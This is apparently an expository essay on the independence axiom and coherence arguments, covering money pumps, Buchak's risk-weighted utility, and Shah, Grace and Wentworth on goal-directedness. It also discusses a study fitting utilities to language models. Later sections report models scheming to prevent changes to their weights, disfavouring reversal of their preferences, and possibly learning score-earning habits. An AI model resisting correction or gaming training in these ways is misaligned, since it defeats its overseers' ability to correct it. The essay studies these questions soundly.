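| What happens when you make a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| You follow it even if you prefer not to | Your preferences already include everything you care about, so acting against them is irrational |
| Your preferences change to suit it | You escape only by giving up the preferences you were defending |
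| You become unable to do anything else | You could still reach for the switch. A real restraint would be an extra option, and someone could charge for it |
| You gain a higher-level preference for being steadfast | Your overall preferences should already take this into account |
| You care about having kept to the plan, so keeping to it is part of the outcome | The bare fact that you once decided something is no reason to do it now |
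| You follow it unless you prefer not to | This doesn't help after tails, because you do prefer the certain million |

Thornley put Gustafsson's objections to Ihor, who replied that a resolute person's preferences are about the whole course of events and never change. After the coin lands tails, they still want to leave the switch at B. A reader then asked in what sense such a person prefers 1A to 1B at all. Another reader answered that they would pick 1A if 1A and 1B were the only options they ever faced.

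That answer makes the position consistent, but also shows how strange it is. Suppose two people both have to choose between 1A and 1B. One has just survived a coin toss that could have left her with nothing, while the other received the offer by post. They want the same things and have the same chances from now on, yet on the resolute view they should choose differently. The first woman would need a reason to care now about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Saving a penny isn't a good enough reason, because she could also save it by having preferences that satisfy independence.

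### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Buchak has developed a theory on which the usual answers to Allais are rational. Her encyclopedia entry describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having no coffee. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by giving the second cup less utility than the first.

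In *risk-weighted expected utility*, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. Then, for each better outcome in turn, we add the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r gives unlikely improvements less weight than expected utility does. For example, if r(p) = p/(2 − p), then r(0.5) is one third. To the second coffee drinker, the coin toss is then worth 0 + ⅓ × 2, or about 0.67 of a cup, so she takes the certain cup.

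For the Allais gambles, let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million 1 and $5 million 1.2:

| | Chance of the prize | r(p) | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 2A | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 2B | 0.45 | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.54 |

The risk-weighted values match the usual answers. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would pick B both times. Losing a tenth of the chance matters more in Choice 1 because a cautious person gives most weight to the worst cases. In Choice 1, one option's worst outcome is $1 million.

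The theory also does well with small bets. Buchak's entry reports a theorem by Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning *any* amount. Refusing the small bet means that the next $110 is worth less to them than the last $100, so the average dollar in it is worth less than ten elevenths as much. They would still refuse if they were $110 richer, so the value of a dollar keeps falling by at least an eleventh every $110. Any amount they could win is therefore worth less than 1,100 times as much to them as a dollar they have now. The $1,000 they could lose is worth more than that, because each dollar is worth more to them the poorer they get.

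Someone who uses r(p) = p/(2 − p) and values every dollar equally doesn't have this problem. To them, the small bet is worth −100 + ⅓ × 210 = −30, so they refuse it. But they will risk $1,000 whenever the prize is more than $2,000.

It matters, though, whether they consider their bets one at a time. Two of the small bets together give a quarter chance of losing $200, a half chance of winning $10 and a quarter chance of winning $220. This package is worth −200 + 0.6 × 210 + 0.143 × 210, or about −44, which is −22 per bet instead of −30. A package of 200 bets is well worth taking. As *On The Independence Axiom* recounts, Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that the more independent gambles you expect to face, the more you should care only about their averages, even if you reject independence. Ihor objects that this holds only where winnings add up, not where each bet multiplies what you have. Armstrong's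 point still seems right for ordinary small bets, so Buchak's theory can disagree with expected utility much less in practice.

The theory doesn't protect anyone from Gustafsson's pump. With the values in the table, a person who looks ahead would pay far more than a penny for the lock, and would accept it even if it cut their chance of $5 million from 45% to 43.5%.

They could be resolute instead, but then they have to say when the plan began. Suppose they planned before knowing whether anyone would offer them Choice 1, and thought the chance of an offer was p. The plan to pick 1A is worth r(p), and the plan to pick 1B is worth 1.2 × r(0.9p), which is higher whenever p is below 8/9. Hardly anyone is 89% sure of such an offer, so a resolute person who plans far enough ahead will gamble in Choice 1 as well, and won't give the usual answers. One commenter on Ihor's post similarly objects that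 resolute choice needs a special moment when people fix their strategy, and that real lives don't begin with one.

### The argument for dropping the axiom

Ihor compares independence to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. For two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. Then János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a consistent geometry without it. Ihor thinks decision theorists should likewise work out a theory without independence, and gives several reasons to expect good results.

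Ihor's argument from the Allais gambles appeals to safety nets. If you will probably get a large sum whatever you choose, he says, you can afford to take more risk with the rest. A commenter noticed that this implies the opposite of the usual answers. In Allais's own version, tickets 12–100 are a safety net when they pay $1 million, and that is when people play safe. The rest of Ihor's discussion is about what people give up when they turn down a guaranteed million. This fits their answers better, though it describes their reasons more than it defends them.

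Ihor also draws on *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Suppose a fair coin flip either adds 50% to your money or takes away 40%, and you bet everything you have each round. Your average gain is 5% a round, but a win and a loss together turn $100 into $90. A growth maximiser would refuse this bet because, in the long run, you will almost certainly lose nearly all your money.

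Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would do the same, as another commenter pointed out, and that person satisfies independence. Ihor answered that growth maximisers use logarithms only where gains multiply, and plain dollars where gains add. Their preference between two gambles can therefore flip when we mix both with a third gamble of a different kind. If the theory works this way, it does violate independence, but it also needs a further rule for comparing gambles valued in dollars with gambles valued in logarithms of dollars. One reader concluded that the theory can't compare such gambles, in which case it violates completeness.

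His treatment of Ellsberg's urn contains a mathematical slip. He claims that uncertainty about the odds lowers your average growth rate, because growth curves downwards as a function of the probability of winning. For someone who bets a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, his formula is

growth = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is a straight line in p. If you bet 20% of your wealth each time, an equal mix of 40% and 80% chances gives the same average growth as a known 60% chance, about 2% a round. He is right that known odds would help you decide how much to bet. But the bets on Ellsberg's urn have fixed stakes, and expected utility maximisers value that kind of information too.

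He is also impressed by how many theories relax independence. Thornley replied that some of the best known, including prospect theory, aim to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. Their success is not evidence that people are right to choose that way.

The most interesting support comes from a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who calls the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that when you observe something, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Some LessWrong users had already rejected this assumption. In *updateless decision theory*, you choose a policy that covers everything you might observe, then follow it. Someone who follows this theory and had settled on B would leave the switch at B after tails.

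A commenter objected that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it compares policies. That seems right, since an agent could rank its policies by expected utility and would then have no reason to favour the usual answers. Being updateless removes one argument for independence, Hammond's, but gives no reason to violate it.

Garrabrant's post *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational* describes agents that multiply utilities where others would add them. Suppose a couple have to choose between two cities, and each partner prefers a different one. Each gives their favourite a utility of 1 and the other city 0, and to be fair they rank options by multiplying their expected utilities. Either city scores 1 × 0 = 0, but tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they would rather toss a coin than choose either city, although the coin can only send them to one of the two. Their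 wish to be fair thus leads them to violate independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each of them.

Like the mother with one treat and two children, the couple could say that a fair procedure is part of the outcome. Otherwise they face the same problem as the Allais chooser. Once the coin has landed, the city it picked scores 0 again and another toss scores 0.25. Unless the first toss still counts, they will want to toss again every time and will never move.

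## Does having a utility function predict behaviour?

The couple who toss a coin to choose between two cities satisfy independence if a fair procedure is part of what they want. A cautious gambler likewise satisfies it if avoiding risk is part of what they want. If we can redescribe what people want freely enough, expected utility theory might permit any behaviour. This matters because people on LessWrong use coherence arguments to predict what advanced AI will do.

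Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay that AI Impacts published, reconstructs the prediction. It starts from the argument that Thornley attacks in *There are no coherence theorems*, which concludes that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. In Grace's version, developers, competition and the AI's own efforts all push it that way, except where fixing an inconsistency costs more than it saves. Two more steps lead from there to danger:

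- Maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal.
- Highly intelligent AIs that pursue goals are dangerous, because they will probably be better than people at getting what they want, and may want something different.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the inference that a system has goals if it maximises expected utility. He uses "goal-directed" in an intuitive sense. For example, a goal-directed system behaves similarly in different situations and gathers resources, and it doesn't act aimlessly.

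### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Picture a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left or right once a second. In three seconds it can produce eight sequences. Suppose it goes left, right, right. Shah's argument runs like this:

- Give that exact sequence a utility of 1, and the other seven a utility of 0.
- The robot has then done the best it could, so it has maximised utility.
- We could have done the same for any of the other seven sequences, so learning that the robot maximises utility doesn't exclude any of them.
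- Twitching on the floor isn't goal-directed, so maximising expected utility doesn't imply being goal-directed.

The construction also works for a robot that reacts to what it sees. The robot gets a point each time it does what its program would have it do after exactly that history, but no points after its first departure from the program. No other way of behaving can score higher than following the program. Suppose the program switches the robot off at the second step, but would have it twitch until the tenth if it were somehow still on. Following the program earns 2 points. Refusing to switch off and then following the program earns only 1, but would earn 1 + 0 + 8 = 9 if points continued after the departure.

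Grace illustrates this freedom with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped the traveller, since she is back where she started without the fares. She isn't worried, because she wanted to visit Paris for a bit and come home. The pizza eater can make the same defence. Having a mushroom slice at noon and having one at five past, after three swaps, are different histories, so an observer can't prove that the eater's preferences are circular.

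Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems for practical reasons, so he doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He argues that the case for danger needs some premise of that kind, because a condition that every possible behaviour meets can't imply that an AI will do anything in particular.

A utility function is informative when it is much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for, and the theorems don't guarantee that a short one exists. A utility function for a robot that twitches a thousand times has to list all thousand twitches, so we can't finish writing it until the robot has stopped. For Robert, the hospital administrator, a single price per life fits everything he has bought and predicts fairly well what he will buy next.

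### Grace's reply

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace tries to supply such a connection.

She first objects that Shah argues about what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. Learning that a die is weighted changes how you should bet, even though every number is still possible. Similarly, coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out twitching.

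This isn't enough by itself, because if every behaviour is already coherent, it is hard to see what could push an agent from one kind of behaviour to another. Grace answers that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs together with what it does. Inventing a utility function that fits the behaviour doesn't show that the agent has it.

Her example is an assistant program that deals with a gym on your behalf:

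| Step | Weekly cost | What you get |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to buy basic membership | $5 | The gym |
| Accepts an upgrade | $7 | The gym, plus morning classes |
| Takes a $1 discount for off-peak use | $6 | The gym in the evenings only |

You end up paying a dollar a week more than the basic price for less than a basic membership. The program might like agreeing to things, in which case its choices aren't a problem. But if it wants you to have a gym membership, wants the membership to be good, and wants you to have money, but weighs these goals inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it has a reason to change, however an observer might defend it.

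Grace admits that it isn't obvious what an inner preference is apart from behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. The other hasn't left because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but we expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Pressure to become coherent could come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents. AI Impacts notes that for an agent to reform itself, it has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, and have the power to change its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than decide that losing money must be acceptable because each trade was acceptable.

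Grace tentatively suggests some reasons why this would make an agent more goal-directed. A reformed agent will probably resemble its old self with less conflict. If it used to be indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards whatever it wants. Two people with different destinations who keep swapping the driver's seat won't get as far as either would alone. So she expects few agents to reform themselves into twitching robots.

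Becoming coherent would not remove every odd preference. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent. Its owner might still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together.

Grace makes no claim about how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais gambles. (She adds that computers have quickly managed things that took humans that long, so this may not be much of a guide.)

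Grace's argument works best for an AI that already cares about ordinary things such as money or clicks, which she thinks is likely. An agent that began by caring about exact histories would only become better at producing them. Shah replied that he had meant something different from the claim she was answering. Grace had allowed for this in the essay, agreeing that an agent could in principle be coherent without seeming goal-directed.

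### Wentworth's theorem

While Grace looks inside the agent, John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) limits what utility can depend on by giving value only to the final state. The agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action completely determine the next one.

Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen, the hall or the study and has one move, which can take it to any room or leave it where it is. A policy says where it goes from each room, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Here are three of them:

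| Policy | From kitchen | From hall | From study | Values that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the study | Study | Study | Study | The study is at least as good as any room |
| Avoid the hall | Study | Kitchen | Study | The kitchen and study tie, and the hall is no better |
| Stay put | Kitchen | Hall | Study | All three rooms tie |

A robot that always stays where it starts will end in the kitchen when it could have reached the hall, so its policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. It will also end in the hall when it could have reached the kitchen, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms have equal value, in which case every policy is optimal. Six of the 27 policies, including this one, end in a different room from each starting point, and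 by the same reasoning none of them is optimal if the robot values any room more than another. Each of the other 21 is optimal for some set of unequal values.

Wentworth's general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If an optimal policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A when both are available, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy then reaches from them. The theorem is that a policy can be optimal for values that differ between final states if and only if these ties don't link all the final states together.

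As worded, this definition leaves out circular preferences. Suppose three starting points each lead to a different pair of pizza toppings, and the policy chooses as the pizza eater would. It never reverses a choice between the same two toppings, yet it is optimal only if all the toppings have the same value. Near the end of his proof, Wentworth counts a circle like this as another inconsistency, and the theorem is correct if the definition includes it.

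Wentworth's proof doesn't require traders or money pumps. He also extends the result to agents that are only nearly optimal, whose inconsistent choices show that two values are close instead of equal. However, the proof only works if the agent always knows which state it is in. The theorem can also allow a lot of aimless behaviour. If the robot has an hour and every room is always one move away, it can wander for 59 minutes and go to the study in the last minute.

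### What utility is allowed to depend on

Wentworth agrees that the result depends on nothing counting before the end. If we can reward the robot along the way, we can always reward whatever it does by enough to outweigh everything else. For the 27 policies, this makes the following difference:

| Utility depends on | A function that fits the robot that stays put | Policies ruled out |
|---|---|---|
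| The final room | Only one that scores all rooms equally | 6 |
| The final room and each action | 1 point for not moving | None |
| The whole history | 1 for what it does, 0 for anything else | None |

Shah and Wentworth don't disagree about the mathematics. Wentworth thinks people who call coherence empty usually misunderstand it, but he makes an exception for Shah, who knew the claim was misleading on its own and was using it to make another point. Wentworth compares coherence to the laws of electric fields. You can produce any field by placing charges in the right spots, but only certain fields are possible in the space away from the charges. In the same way, coherence restricts what an agent does at a distance from the things it cares about directly.

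Restricting utility to final states is too strict for people. The traveller's final state is being at home without the price of two fares, so by this standard her holiday was a waste. Utility over histories is too permissive, because it can make any behaviour count as rational. A sensible compromise is to let utility depend on any part of the future that comes after the choices we are judging. When the traveller books her journey in March, she cares about a week in Paris in June. If she then pays for a series of ticket changes that leaves her with her original ticket, she has wasted money by her own standards.

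That still leaves open what an AI will care about. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function of this restricted kind. Even a reviewer who relies on the post to argue that AI is dangerous concedes, in a comment on the same theorem, that whether an agent is undermining its own goals depends on what those goals are about.

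The usual answer is that developers train AIs on results. A program that ran in circles would score badly, so training would remove any preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect AIs that care about results, and Shah can accept it because it is the sort of extra premise he asked for. But it is a claim about training, and it could be wrong in ways that we couldn't discover from a theorem. For example, an AI might learn habits that earned high scores in training without caring about the results.

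### Measuring the preferences of language models

We can also fit utilities to what existing AIs choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

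There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, too many to ask about them all, so the researchers concentrated on outcomes that were nearly level or that they had seldom compared. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility seems to fluctuate from one answer to the next. The predicted chance that x beats y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

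where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Larger models were more decisive, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Coin flips would produce them a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its prizes.

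Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities carried over to other answers by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities help predict these answers but leave many unexplained.

The researchers also tested whether the results depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the rankings are not an accident of one prompt, at least for those two models. But every version forced a choice between two short descriptions.

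### What the fitted utilities show

This study avoids Shah's objection. The researchers fixed the 500 outcomes before seeing any answers and checked the fitted utilities against comparisons they hadn't used for fitting. They used 1,000 numbers, two per outcome, to account for choices among 124,750 pairs. A model that answered at random would have failed this test, whereas any behaviour would pass a test that allows utility over whole histories.

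The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent can have complete preferences and be indifferent between many things. A forced choice also doesn't reveal preferential gaps. Detecting them would require Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option. The variances could even hide a gap. If a dollar raises an option's average utility by 0.1 and the two variances add up to 100, the predicted chance of choosing it rises from 50% to only 50.4%, so a failure to respond to the dollar would look like noise.

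Asking in both orders has a similar drawback. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent. That prevents a habit from looking like a preference, but it also makes a model with no view look the same as one that finds the two outcomes equally good.

One result suggests that larger models are *less* coherent in an important way. The researchers offered $1,000 now or various sums later, and found that as models became more capable, their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better. On that pattern the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a dollar n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of a dollar now:

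| | $1,000 | $1,500 a month later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a year ahead | 1,000/13 ≈ 77 | 1,500/14 ≈ 107 | Wait for $1,500 |
| Deciding when the $1,000 is due | 1,000 | 1,500/2 = 750 | Take $1,000 |

An agent like this would pay a penny to reserve the $1,500, and a year later pay another to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic curve as a sign that models put considerable weight on the future, but they don't mention that it makes an agent reverse its plans. (People discount in much the same way.)

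It is also unclear whose preferences the utilities describe. The researchers inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. The two kinds of question give different summaries if utility only summarises a set of choices, but at least one of them is misleading if utility measures something the model wants.

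Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models aren't just repeating opinions, because isolated opinions wouldn't fit together so well. They also trained simple programs to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and these did better on larger models. This shows that the models contain information about the utilities, which bears on Grace's question about inner preferences, but not that this information controls what they do. A system that was good at predicting what a sensible person would say could also give consistent answers. The researchers found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect the reason is overlapping training data. That would fit this explanation too.

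According to the original argument, advanced AIs will seek resources and protect their goals. The evidence for this is mixed. Larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which their strongest preferences would be reversed. They were also more opposed to gaining power by force, but their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with size. Mazeika and colleagues say these results don't show that current models resist changes to their values. The models, now more than a year and a half old, were only answering questions about imagined outcomes, and predicting what an AI will do with real resources requires observing it use them.

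### Other kinds of mind

Anna Salamon (2024), in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, asks whether all minds become agents with a fixed utility function as they get smarter. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their own weights, the numbers that determine how they respond. This could be a sign that intelligent systems tend towards maximising expected utility, but the models could also be imitating what people have written about AI. If so, they might have behaved differently had people made different predictions. Salamon suspects that a mind could model itself on any of several simple patterns, each of which strengthens itself for a while.

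Her tentative example of another pattern is an economy, which gets better at achieving things over time but has no fixed utility function. Suppose Ann has £120 and wants her town to build a library, while Ben has £100 and wants a swimming pool. The town builds whatever attracts more money, so it builds the library. Now suppose there is a chance of a flood, and Ann spends £50 on sandbags. If the flood never comes, she has £70 left and the town builds the pool. A possibility that both options share has changed which one the town picks, which violates independence. Salamon admits that she has no theory of how an economy could protect itself from thieves or invaders, but she also has no theory of how an expected utility maximiser could stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

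One commenter replied that asking how much a mind cares about the future makes the question clearer. Other things equal, an AI that cares only about the number of future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. The commenter calls this self-evident, because competing successfully here just means having more effect on the distant future. Salamon isn't sure that such an AI would win in the ordinary sense. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general and leaving them largely unsupervised. Minds that didn't share its goal would then do most of the thinking.
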